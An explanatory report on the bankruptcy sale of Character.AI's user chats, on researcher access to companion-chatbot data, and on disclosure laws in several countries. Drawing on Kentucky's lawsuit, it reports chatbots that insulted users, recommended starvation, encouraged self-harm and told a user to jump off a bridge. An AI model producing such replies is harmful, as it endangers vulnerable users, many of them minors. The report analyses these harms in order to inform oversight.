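In 2023, Gosling, Dale and Zheng released PIPPA, a dataset of Character.AI chats. Role-play enthusiasts had used a browser script to copy their own chats and submit them. The dataset is useful for studying how people write role-play, and developers have trained models on it. But contributors could leave out any conversation they didn't want strangers to read, and the chats predate Character.AI's move to open models.

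The donated chats are useful because Zhang and colleagues could compare them with each donor's questionnaire answers, but only about one in five of the people surveyed donated any. People with a troubling attachment to a character might be less willing than others to share their chats, or more willing because they hope to be understood, so we can't tell which way this skews the results. Donors contributed an average of nearly 2,000 messages each, and a few very heavy users could dominate any count of messages.

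Character descriptions, benchmark answers, forum posts and simulations are easier to collect, but none of them records ordinary users' conversations. Chai came closest to providing such records in 2023, when it published conversations and labels from its early engagement training. Those chats are now more than three years old, and Chai had no particular reason to make them representative, since it picked them for training.

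A platform would also have to decide whether to sample messages or users. Suppose nine users send 10 messages a day each and a tenth sends 910. The tenth user would account for 91% of a random sample of messages but only 10% of a random sample of users. Sampling messages is better for estimating how many harmful replies the platform sends, and sampling users is better for estimating how many people receive one.

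### Why platforms can't simply publish chats

Conversations with characters often include sexual role-play, family quarrels and thoughts of suicide. Removing names gives users only limited protection. Sydney Saubestre, a privacy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Smalley that many people do not realise how easily months of detailed chats can identify them.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a platform has 12 million users, and a chat reveals that its author is a nurse (one user in 500), has twins (one in 100) and lost a husband last March (one in 300). If these facts are independent of one another, the expected number of users who match all three is

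12,000,000 × 1/500 × 1/100 × 1/300 = 0.8

The nurse is therefore probably the only match, and anyone who knows her could recognise her. In 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches with a number in place of each user's name, and reporters at *The New York Times* soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches.

Chats also contain private facts about people who never used the platform. A teenager who uses a character to rehearse an argument with his mother may describe her drinking or her debts. If he agreed to share his chats, those details could be released without her consent.

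Minors' chats are even harder to obtain, because a child usually can't give legally valid consent alone, and asking a parent for permission may reveal that the child has been using the platform. Some chats may also be illegal to share. In Australia and Canada, the law on child abuse material can cover written text, so a researcher who downloaded a large unfiltered set of role-play chats could commit an offence without reading them.

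Publication is also permanent. A user can ask a company to delete a chat, but nobody can recall copies that others have already downloaded.

### Safer ways to give researchers access

Approved researchers can study the chats in a secure room, which can be a real room or a locked-down remote computer, where they can read or analyse the records but not copy them out. Staff check every table for identifying details before releasing it. National statistics offices have long handled tax and health records this way. This suits questions that require reading whole conversations, such as whether a character gradually isolated a user from her friends. A few strangers still read private chats, however, so the platform should let users opt out.

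For other questions, a company could publish aggregate statistics, such as the share of conversations that mention self-harm in each age group. Anthropic does something similar with a system called Clio, which sorts conversations with its chatbot Claude into topics and leaves out those that too few people discuss. But even totals can reveal something about one person. Suppose a platform reports on Monday that 412 users in a small town have discussed suicide, and the total falls to 411 after a woman deletes her account on Tuesday. Neighbours who know she deleted it can infer that she had discussed suicide.

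Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each total. For a count to which each person can add at most one, a standard method draws the noise from a bell-like distribution (the Laplace distribution) with scale

b = 1/ε

where a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. With ε = 0.5, b is 2, and the noise is smaller than 6 in 95 cases out of 100. That would hide whether the count was 411 or 412 but would hardly affect a count of 40,000. It would make a count of three nearly useless, so the method is poor at measuring very rare harms. Each new question also uses up some privacy, because someone who could ask the same question hundreds of times could average out the noise.

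Audited queries suit researchers who want to run their own tests. A team writes a program, the company runs it on the logs, and the team receives only the results. For example, the program could score 100,000 random replies with the classifier from the NDSS benchmark. That would be enough to estimate a rate of one harmful reply in 1,000 to within about a fifth, apart from the classifier's own errors. An independent auditor would have to confirm that the company ran the program on all its logs rather than a favorable selection. The auditor could do this by holding several hundred test conversations on the platform beforehand, without telling the company which they are, and checking that the program can find them.

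A company could also ask users to share their conversations. The Allen Institute for AI collected about a million ChatGPT conversations for its WildChat dataset by offering free access to people who agreed to share them. A character platform could improve on this by inviting users at random. If it invited 20,000 and 2,000 agreed, it could compare those who agreed with those who didn't by age, hours of use and safety flags, and researchers could correct for the differences. They couldn't correct for reasons for refusing that weren't reflected in the company's records.

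### What leaks have revealed

Outsiders have occasionally seen role-play data because a service failed to protect it. In 2024 someone stole data from Muah.AI, a companion service. The stolen data included users' prompts and 1.9 million email addresses, according to Have I Been Pwned, a website that catalogues data breaches. Some of the prompts asked for sexual material about children. The service had stored prompts together with email addresses, so anyone with the data could link a prompt to the person who wrote it.

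In 2025 the security company UpGuard found language model servers that their operators had left open to the internet. A few were running sexual role-play. In 24 hours UpGuard collected about 1,000 prompts containing 108 different scenarios, five of them about children. Neither leak can show how common such requests are on large platforms, because nobody knows how the exposed users differ from other people.

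Futurism reported that Character.AI appears to have accidentally let some users see other people's chat histories. Users' privacy therefore depends on the company's engineering as well as its policies, and a sale would put another company in charge of both.

### How the chats came up for sale

Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month when it filed for bankruptcy, according to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026). It asked the court in Delaware to let it sell or license nearly all its assets "free and clear", which means a buyer would generally not inherit the company's debts or claims against it.

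Such sales often begin with a "stalking horse", a bidder whose signed offer sets the minimum for an auction. Character.AI had two. Disney bid for a licence to some of Character.AI's technology, and a new company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC bid for almost everything else, including the app, the models and the users' chats.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1 | Character.AI changes its privacy policy while looking for a buyer |
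| September 18 | Disney and Character.AI sign an agreement on transition services |
| October 12 | Character.AI files for bankruptcy |
| October 27 | The US Trustee asks for a privacy ombudsman |
| November 13 | Smirks and Pangs registers as a company in Delaware |
| November 14 | Character.AI names it as the opening bidder for the platform |
| November 18 | The US Trustee appoints the ombudsman |
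| Late November | 42 attorneys general object to the sale |
| December 1 | Auction |
| December 7–8 | Court hearing on the sale |
| About December 31 | Expected completion |

The court notice in Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) originally set the hearing for December 3 and 4. Even with the extra days, the hearing is only eight weeks after the filing. Jones argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models and whether it had the right to use the data. A pause would give the court better information, but at the reported rate of loss, each month of delay would cost about a third of the winning cash bid. The company might run out of money, and a sale after a shutdown would probably be worse for users who want to keep their characters.

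### The privacy ombudsman

American bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal data if a company's privacy policy prohibits giving customers' data to outsiders and that policy is in force on the day the company files for bankruptcy. The company can then sell the data only if the sale is consistent with the policy, or if a judge approves it after an ombudsman has advised the court. To approve the sale, the judge must find no evidence that it would break other laws.

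The company changed its policy on July 1 and argued that the new version, which was in force in October, already permitted the sale, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Smalley reports that the US Trustee called the policy "ambiguous" and wanted the company to document earlier versions, whether they mentioned such a transfer, and how it told users about the changes. Someone who stopped using the app in 2024 might never have seen the new wording, although the company may still hold their chats.

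On October 30 the judge, Brendan Shannon, encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. He later ordered the appointment, and the Trustee chose Lucy Thomson, a data privacy specialist. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026) describes her task as advising the court on how any sale would affect consumers' privacy. She cannot block the sale herself, but her advice could be influential because she is independent of the company, the bidders and the states.

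### What the states objected to

The coalition of states grew from 40 attorneys general in October to 42 in November. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* names 41 states and the District of Columbia, including California and Florida. According to the Illinois Attorney General, the buyer would get the chats from each of more than 21 million American accounts, linked to the user's profile, internet address and possibly other location data. For users whom Character.AI had flagged, the buyer would also get the company's risk scores.

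Risk scores could help a researcher find out whether the company recognised people in danger. An insurer or employer could also do a lot of damage with them, and the people concerned may not know they have been scored. *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America warned the judge that advertising companies and data brokers could exploit the chats.

The states' main complaint was that the sale terms did not restrict what the buyer could do with all this data. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the states had set nine conditions, and that the draft contract Character.AI filed in early November included none of them. The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on November 16 did address users' consent, age checks and minors. But *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without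 further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that these were Character.AI's assurances to the buyer, and that they expired when the sale closed. The buyer made no privacy or safety commitments for the period after that.

The same contract required a court order that let the chats move "without requiring any further consent", cleared the buyer of liability for users' earlier interactions with the platform, and imposed no duties on the buyer that it had not accepted. The families' lawsuits against Character.AI give a buyer an understandable reason to want these terms, but the terms would also make it harder for the judge to add the conditions that the states wanted.

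Saubestre told Smalley that a new owner would have to follow the old privacy policy until users agreed to a change. The attorneys general say the buyer would not have to. Both can be right, because she was describing the general legal position before anyone had seen the contract, and they were objecting to what the contract required. The judge could avoid a later dispute by writing the duty to follow the old policy into the order.

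The states also quote a line from Character.AI's policy, "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." Most users would probably take this to mean nobody could buy their chats. The company can reasonably reply that California's privacy law generally doesn't count a transfer of customer records as a sale when a buyer takes over the business in bankruptcy, as long as the buyer uses the records consistently with the law. This argument is much weaker for children under 13, because federal law requires a parent's verified permission before a company shares a child's information.

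Some of the objections concerned secrecy. According to the Illinois Attorney General, Character.AI gave bidders information about its safety failures and legal risks that it had not given to the court, the states or users. The company also asked to keep the identity of the buyer's backer confidential. Hong reports that it considered the name commercially sensitive because disclosure might expose the backer's investment strategy. The judge made disclosure a condition of approving the opening bid, and Character.AI then named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, Dupré reports.

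The states objected separately to Disney's licence, according to Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*.

### The result of the auction

Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the platform on December 1. It opened with a bid of $10 million in cash and finished with $24.7 million, the figure in The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Character.AI values the whole bid at more than $32 million, so over $7 million of it is not cash. A second bidder, Immersive Holdings, offered $22.5 million plus other benefits and can buy the platform if the first deal fails.

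Disney won its licence for $20 million. According to Faisal, it covers code for training and safety but not users' data or finished models. Disney has said it will hire most of Character.AI's workforce. The opening contract for the platform required the buyer to hire only the company's top lawyer. The people who know how the filters work may therefore go to Disney, while the chats and models go to Smirks and Pangs. The new owner could recruit its own safety staff, but *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* gives only a general promise to maintain "high safety and privacy standards".

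In that announcement, Character.AI denies that this is "a sale of user data to a data buyer". It says the new owner will keep running the platform, and that users' information has to be transferred so that users can still open their accounts, characters and chat histories. This is a fair point, because a user who has written a story with Silas Crane for two years would lose it if the court separated the app from the chats. But a company that runs the app could also use the chats for advertising, or sell them a year later. The buyer's current plans matter less to users than whether the court order limits what the buyer and any later owner can do with the chats.

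The judge has not yet approved either deal. At the hearing on December 7 and 8, he could approve the terms, reject them or add conditions.

### Which minors' chats would stay behind

Character.AI has said that it will not transfer the accounts or data of under-18 users to Smirks and Pangs. It announced this substantial concession after the attorneys general demanded that any sale exclude children's chats. How well the concession protects children depends on what counts as an under-18 account.

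The obvious gap is children who gave a false date of birth and whom the company's age-inference software has not identified. A less obvious gap is users who joined as minors and have since turned 18, because their accounts are now adult accounts but may contain years of conversations from childhood.

This second group could be large. The count of 2.1 million minors' accounts is for March 2025. Anyone who was at least 16 years and three months old then will have turned 18 by mid-December 2026. If the users' ages were spread evenly from 13 to 17, those users would hold 35% of the accounts, or about 735,000.

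The states asked the court to protect chats that users "created when they were minors", which would solve this problem. Character.AI could apply the rule without collecting any new information, by leaving out each message for which

date of message < date of birth + 18 years

It's also unclear what would happen to the chats that stay behind. Deleting them would protect children from a future leak or sale, but it would also destroy evidence for Kentucky's pending lawsuit and records that researchers would need to learn whether the company's protections worked. An independent custodian could hold an encrypted copy for courts and approved researchers until a fixed date, then destroy it.

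### Models trained on deleted chats

The sale includes Character.AI's models as well as its logs, and the company trained models on users' chats. Leaving a child's account out of the sale does not remove what a model has already learned from the child's chats.

Suppose the company tuned a model on 50 million messages, 5 million of them from minors. During training, each small batch of messages slightly changes a very large number of weights, and every later change builds on the earlier ones, so no identifiable group of weights corresponds to the minors' messages. If the company then deletes those 5 million messages from its servers, the model doesn't change and will write the same kinds of replies.

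A model may also have memorised some of its training text. One test is to give it the first half of a distinctive message, such as an unusual sentence about someone's family, and see whether it supplies the rest. A correct completion is good evidence of memorisation, but if the model fails, a different prompt may still recover the message. Jones notes that European data protection authorities have warned that people can sometimes recover personal information from models. He adds that nobody has established whether Sewell Setzer's chats are still in the company's data or helped train its models.

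Two orders from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, show that deletion can extend to models:

- **Everalbum (2021).** The company ran a photo storage app with face recognition. The order required it to destroy models and algorithms it had developed with biometric information from users' photos.
- **WW International and Kurbo (2022).** WW, formerly Weight Watchers, offered a weight-loss app called Kurbo to children. The order required the companies to destroy certain children's data, along with any models or algorithms built with personal information that the app had collected from children under 13.

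The attorneys general cite such cases and want the court to exclude both sensitive data and the models trained on it. The Kurbo order is the closer precedent because it concerned children. But both companies settled with the FTC, so the remedy wasn't tested in court in either case. No court has found that Character.AI used the chats unlawfully. The judge also wouldn't have to order anyone to destroy a model, since he could refuse to let the company sell it.

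Character.AI could often replace a disputed model. For a model based on Qwen or Llama, it could go back to the original open version and redo only the tuning, without the minors' messages. That would take computing power and staff, and the new version might suit users less well. For one of its own Kaiju models, it would need a saved copy from before the model trained on any disputed chats. Researchers have developed "unlearning" methods that adjust a finished model to weaken the influence of chosen data. These are usually cheaper than retraining, but it is hard to prove that they worked.

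Any of these remedies requires knowing which chats went into which model. According to the states' filings, Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had kept records identifying, in material respects, where each model's transferred training data came from and which consents applied. Jones wants someone to review these records thoroughly before the sale. A reviewer could start with one model and check whether the records include the ages of the users whose chats trained it. If they don't, neither the company nor a buyer can show that the model is free of children's data.

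A rule that removed every model trained on minors' chats could also make the platform less safe. Software that infers whether a user is a child probably had to learn from examples of children's behaviour, and a self-harm classifier may have learned from teenagers' messages. If the new owner had to delete both, more children might reach open-ended chat, and the platform might direct fewer users in danger to help. The court could distinguish between models by purpose, letting the buyer keep a safety classifier under strict limits but refusing to transfer a model that uses what children wrote to produce more engaging replies.

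## What laws, regulators and courts make platforms disclose

Character.AI had to disclose its losses, its bidders and the terms for transferring its users' chats when it went bankrupt. According to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, anyone can download the main documents from a website run by the company's claims agent. A solvent platform usually discloses this kind of information only when a regulator, a statute or a lawsuit forces it to.

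| Instrument | Who sees the answers | Who checks them | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety transparency notice | eSafety; the public gets a summary | No technical checks in 2025 | Fines of up to A$825,000 a day |
| FTC study order | The FTC, which may publish a report | FTC staff | A court order and daily fines |
| California's SB 243 | A state office, which posts the data | No audit required | Injured users can sue |
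| California's AB 2013 | The public | No audit required | No penalty in the law itself |
| EU Digital Services Act | The public | Outside auditors, for the largest services only | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| UK Online Safety Act | Ofcom, the regulator; the public, for the largest services | Ofcom, which can demand tests | Fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
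| China's rules on human-like AI | Government regulators | Government regulators | Orders to fix or suspend the service |
| Discovery in a lawsuit | The other side's lawyers, and sometimes the public | Opposing lawyers, who can question witnesses under oath | Penalties from the judge |

### Australia's transparency notices

eSafety sent its notices to Chai, Character.AI, Chub AI and Nomi on October 16, 2025. They rest on the Basic Online Safety Expectations, a set of standards that the Australian government wrote for online services. The published findings cover eight themes: harmful material, age assurance, governance and testing, choice of models, training data, users' messages, sentiment analysis and the models' replies.

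The regulator, eSafety, asked for the name and version number of every model in use, but its public summary gives only the percentage of each type. A researcher who gets a dangerous reply from Chai can't use the summary to find out which model produced it. eSafety says it withheld sensitive details, such as information that could affect public safety. That is a good reason to withhold a list of blocked words, but a weaker one for withholding the name of an open model that anyone can download.

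eSafety did not test whether the answers were true. It could have checked some of them cheaply, for example by opening an account and typing messages that a company said it would block. Publishing the companies' own words, with the sensitive parts removed, would also have let readers resolve contradictions such as the one over Nomi's filters.

The notices covered only four services and one three-month period. JanitorAI, SpicyChat and PolyBuzz did not receive one, and eSafety says that choosing a company did not signal special concern about it. Australian law also allows periodic notices, which require a company to answer at regular intervals. Repeated answers would show whether Chai's filters covered more of its models a year later.

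A company that ignores a notice can be fined up to A$825,000 a day. The A$49.5 million penalty that eSafety mentions in its findings is for breaking Australia's separate safety codes and standards. In 2023, eSafety fined X, formerly Twitter, A$610,500 for inadequate answers to a notice about child abuse material, and X lost its challenge in court.

After the notices, the three services still operating in Australia reported changes they had made or planned. Chai and Character.AI introduced limits on access. Chai also upgraded its system for user reports, and Nomi worked on age assurance and better detection of child abuse and self-harm material.

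The notices may have prompted some of these changes, but Character.AI had other reasons to act. It announced the end of open-ended chat for minors 13 days after the notice, when it was also facing families' lawsuits and questions from American regulators.

Chub AI blocked Australian users on October 1, 15 days before its notice, so the withdrawal wasn't a reaction to the notice. At the time, eSafety was already discussing its expectations with the company. The notice still included questions about July to September, when Chub AI served Australians.

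### The Federal Trade Commission and Congress

On September 11, 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. They were Alphabet, Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The agency used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

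The questions cover much of what outsiders can't see. The FTC asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after release. It also asked how they enforce age limits and what they do with personal information from chats. Character.AI was the only specialist character platform among the seven companies, so even a full report would reveal little about Chai or JanitorAI.

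The FTC does not appear to have published any findings from its 2025 chatbot study by December 6, 2026. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and didn't publish its report until September 2024. At that pace, the chatbot report would come out in the middle of 2029. Such reports tend to describe an industry as a whole, because the law protects trade secrets in the companies' answers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* describes a newer investigation that is separate from the 2025 study.

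Congress does not appear to have passed any law requiring character platforms to disclose safety data. In October 2025, senators introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to tell users that they are not human. It does not appear to have passed either and, like the NO FAKES Act, will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes by then. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress in November 2025 to oppose a moratorium on state AI laws that would have put rules like California's at risk.

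### California's two laws

SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, covers "companion chatbots", meaning AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The definition fits most character platforms and sets no minimum number of users or staff. It excludes customer service bots and some video game characters.

As enacted, the law has four main requirements:

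- The company must tell users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human.
- It must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users to crisis services, and must publish the details on its website.
- If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that they are talking to an AI. It must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against encouraging the minor to have sex.
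- From July 1, 2027, it must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention.

The annual report must describe the company's protocols and include how many times it referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year. The office then posts the data online. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 or their actual losses, whichever is greater.

The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. Suppose two platforms each have 1,000 users a year who write about suicide, but one detects 900 of them and the other detects 100. If each sends one referral to every user it detects, the platform with better detection will report nine times as many referrals and may look nine times as dangerous. Readers would also need an estimate of how many cases each platform missed, but the law doesn't require platforms to provide one.

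Character.AI's first report would cover 2026, but the company expects to hand the platform to a new owner around December 31. The law requires a count of the referrals that "the operator" issued, so the new owner could argue that it issued none that year.

*California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (State of California, 2024) requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data. It covers systems released to Californians since January 1, 2022, whether free or paid. The documentation must include the sources or owners of the datasets, when the developers collected the data, whether they bought or licensed it, whether it contains personal information or copyrighted work, and whether they cleaned it and why.

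The law treats fine-tuning as training, so a platform that tunes an open model on its users' chats counts as a developer. The platform must update its documentation before releasing any version that fine-tuning has materially changed. A company like Chai, which reported deploying more than 100 models a week, might have to update its documentation constantly, although one document could presumably cover many similar models.

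AB 2013 has two large gaps for character platforms. It doesn't cover the hidden instructions that shape each character, because a creator's description isn't training data. It also requires documentation only of data "used by the developer", so a platform that tunes Qwen could argue that it needs to describe only the data it added. The law sets no penalty, so California would probably have to enforce it through its general unfair competition law, which allows fines of up to $2,500 per violation.

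### Europe, the United Kingdom and China

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring the moderation figures that character platforms don't publish. Companies it covers must report each year on the content they removed, the complaints they received, and the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Character.AI's statement to eSafety that it had no single error rate would be hard to reconcile with the error-rate requirement.

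The Act's reporting duties do not apply to small companies, broadly those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. Nomi, with seven employees, may well be exempt. The strictest duties, such as undergoing independent audits and giving approved researchers access to data, apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Character.AI has never reported that many monthly users worldwide.

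It is also unclear how much of a character platform the Act covers. A public character profile is clearly something a user posted, but a reply the company's model writes in a private chat may not be. A platform could therefore report the profiles it removed and leave out the conversations, where most of the harm occurs.

The EU's AI Act has a simpler rule with no exemption for small companies. Since August 2, 2026, providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The rule addresses characters that claim to be human, but it produces no safety data.

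The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model has this duty only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Role-play tuning normally uses far less. A platform running a version of Qwen it has tuned would therefore have to describe its tuning data in California but not in Europe.

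In the United Kingdom, Ofcom said in an open letter in November 2024 that the Online Safety Act covers services where users make and share chatbots, and treats what those chatbots write as user-generated content. Character platforms of any size must therefore assess the risk of illegal content and protect children. The Act applied less clearly to private companions like Replika's, and in February 2026 the government announced plans to cover all AI chatbots.

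In Britain, only the largest services must publish transparency reports, and character platforms probably fall below the thresholds. But Ofcom can demand information from any service the Act covers, require a company to run a test and show it the results, and appoint an outside expert to examine the company. Ofcom has the strongest powers to check on companies of any regulator discussed here outside China, although the public may never see what it finds.

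China has written rules specifically for AI services that imitate human personalities and offer emotional interaction. They took effect on July 15, 2026. Providers must make clear that the user is talking to an AI, remind users to take a break after long periods of use, and respond when a user appears to be in danger. A service must assess its safety and report to the authorities once it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. These thresholds are low enough to include fairly small platforms.

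These reports go to the government and aren't normally made public. The rules cover services offered to people in mainland China, so they apply to Xingye, MiniMax's character app there, but not necessarily to Talkie, its version for other countries.

### The Garcia ruling and the settlement

Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death could have produced the fullest public record of how Character.AI worked. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing partly that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write because users have a right to receive speech. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of the claims continue.

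Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights. But she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words that a language model strings together should count as speech. She also allowed product liability claims over alleged defects in the app's design, but not over the ideas its characters expressed.

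The company could have raised the speech argument again with more evidence, and other courts don't have to follow one trial judge's ruling. News reports that a court had ruled that chatbots have no free speech rights were therefore wrong.

After a ruling like this, a case normally moves further into discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Garcia's lawyers could ask for internal safety tests and staff emails that journalists couldn't obtain. But companies usually mark such documents confidential, and the public sees them only if someone files them in court and the judge doesn't seal them.

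The January 2026 settlement came ten months before the planned trial. Much of what the public knows about Sewell Setzer's conversations comes from the complaint, which his mother could base partly on his user account. Outsiders have a much harder time finding out what the company's staff knew.

The unsettled speech question also affects disclosure laws. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court held that the requirement probably forced them to express opinions on controversial subjects. A law requiring platforms to report how many characters they removed, or which model they use, should be easier to defend because those are plain facts.

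### The states' cases

Kentucky sued Character.AI on January 8, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls it the first chatbot harm case by a state. Kentucky wants civil penalties and an order barring the company from continuing to offer technology the state considers dangerous, according to The Record's *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law*. Route Fifty's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026) quotes the company's response that it would "continue to defend our technology".

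The first version of the complaint had many specific allegations blacked out. Kentucky filed an unredacted version on October 7, nine months later and five days before the bankruptcy. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) reports that the unredacted version describes chatbots that insulted a user's appearance and recommended starvation, and one that encouraged someone who was thinking about cutting themselves. It is unclear whether a tester provoked these messages or an ordinary teenager received them without asking.

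The new version also describes a March 2025 email to the company's help centre, in which a user reported that a chatbot had become aggressive, mocked them as a child with a mental illness and told them to jump off a bridge. Outside testing can't produce evidence of what users told the company. But one email doesn't show how many similar complaints the company received or what staff did about them.

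Other parts of the complaint rest on public material. The Kentucky Attorney General quotes Noam Shazeer, the company's co-founder, saying in a 2023 podcast interview that he wanted to "launch as fast as we can". The complaint cites DemandSage, a statistics website, for its claim of over 20 million monthly users, so it does not independently verify that figure.

Pennsylvania's case over the "psychiatrist" Emilie is also pending. Even if both states can continue their cases during the bankruptcy, they would have to collect any money through the bankruptcy court. If the judge approves a sale free of existing claims, an order against the old company may have little effect on the platform. Kentucky also sued the two founders personally, and they are not bankrupt, so its case could still make documents public after the sale.

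The states conducting the wider investigation that the Illinois Attorney General described have published their conclusions but not most of the evidence. Bot Mutiny reports that they negotiated with the company over safety terms but "could not reach agreement" before it filed for bankruptcy.

A settlement with a state can make a company's internal documents public. Minnesota's 1998 settlement with tobacco companies opened millions of pages of the companies' documents to the public, and in 2021 the consulting firm McKinsey agreed to release documents about its work for opioid makers. The law firm representing Kentucky had a leading role in the opioid litigation, according to Bloomberg Government, so it knows this option. Kentucky could ask the company to publish internal safety tests and complaint records, with users' names and conversations removed.

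### Objections to compulsory disclosure

Compliance costs money, and some of these companies are tiny. A seven-person company like Nomi can't answer long, differing questionnaires from a dozen governments without taking people away from other work, possibly including safety. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that Character.AI listed "regulatory engagement" among the causes of its cash shortage, though it listed high costs first.

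Some useful disclosures take little work. A platform already knows which models it runs and can count the characters it removes. To estimate how often replies are harmful, one employee could read 1,000 random replies, with users' names removed, in a little over eight hours at 30 seconds each. If ten were harmful, the true rate would probably lie between 0.5% and 1.8%. This sample is too small to measure rare harms, so regulators could ask bigger companies to review more replies.

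Trade secrets are a stronger objection to publishing detailed training data, which a rival could use to copy a successful model. xAI sued California over AB 2013 on these grounds in December 2025, and a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. The objection is much weaker for results such as the share of Chai's replies that encourage self-harm, because a competitor would learn almost nothing valuable from them. Regulators could keep dataset details confidential and publish only whether the company had screened the data and how well its tools worked.

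Disclosure can also help abusers. Anyone who knows the words on a blocklist can avoid them, and someone looking for illegal material could use published failure rates to find the weakest platform. eSafety's summary arguably helped people find a weak platform when it reported that Chub AI had no filters on its replies. Chub AI's users had probably noticed already, since people on Reddit openly compare how restrictive the platforms are. Regulators could reduce the risk by giving a company 90 days to fix a serious weakness before publishing it, as security researchers often do with software flaws. They never need to publish the blocked words.

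Finally, a platform can leave a country, as Chub AI did when it blocked Australia. Adults lost a service they had chosen, though anyone with a VPN could still reach it. Based on eSafety's survey, roughly 10,000 Australian children had ever used the site. The block probably kept out some children who would have found it by accident, but it did little to protect those determined to get in, and it reduced the regulator's influence over the company.

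Governments can give platforms less reason to leave by agreeing on one short form that a platform can fill in once and send to all of them. It could list the models in use and the dates they changed, the number of characters removed for each reason, the median and slowest response times to reports, and the results of the random sample. None of this would reveal users' conversations, training data or the words on a blocklist.
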